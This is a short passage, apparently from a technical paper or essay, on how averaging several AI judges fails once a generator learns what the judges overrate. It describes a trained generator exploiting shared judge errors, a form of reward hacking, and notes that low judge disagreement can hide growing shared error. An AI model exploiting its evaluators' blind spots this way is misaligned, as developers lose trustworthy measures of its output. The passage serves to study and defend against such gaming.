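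Averaging judges has the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches in which earlier scores influence later candidates, but only if, regardless of earlier candidates and scores, the judges' average error on the next candidate stays centred on zero with tails as light as before. A generator that has learned what the judges overrate, as Zhou's trained generator had, breaks that condition.

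The judges may also agree more after such training, because the generator produces more answers that they all overrate. Their disagreement would then be low even though their shared error had grown. A developer therefore needs to repeat the outside checks on new outputs after each round of training and use the results to choose N, $\lambda$ or $\beta$ again.
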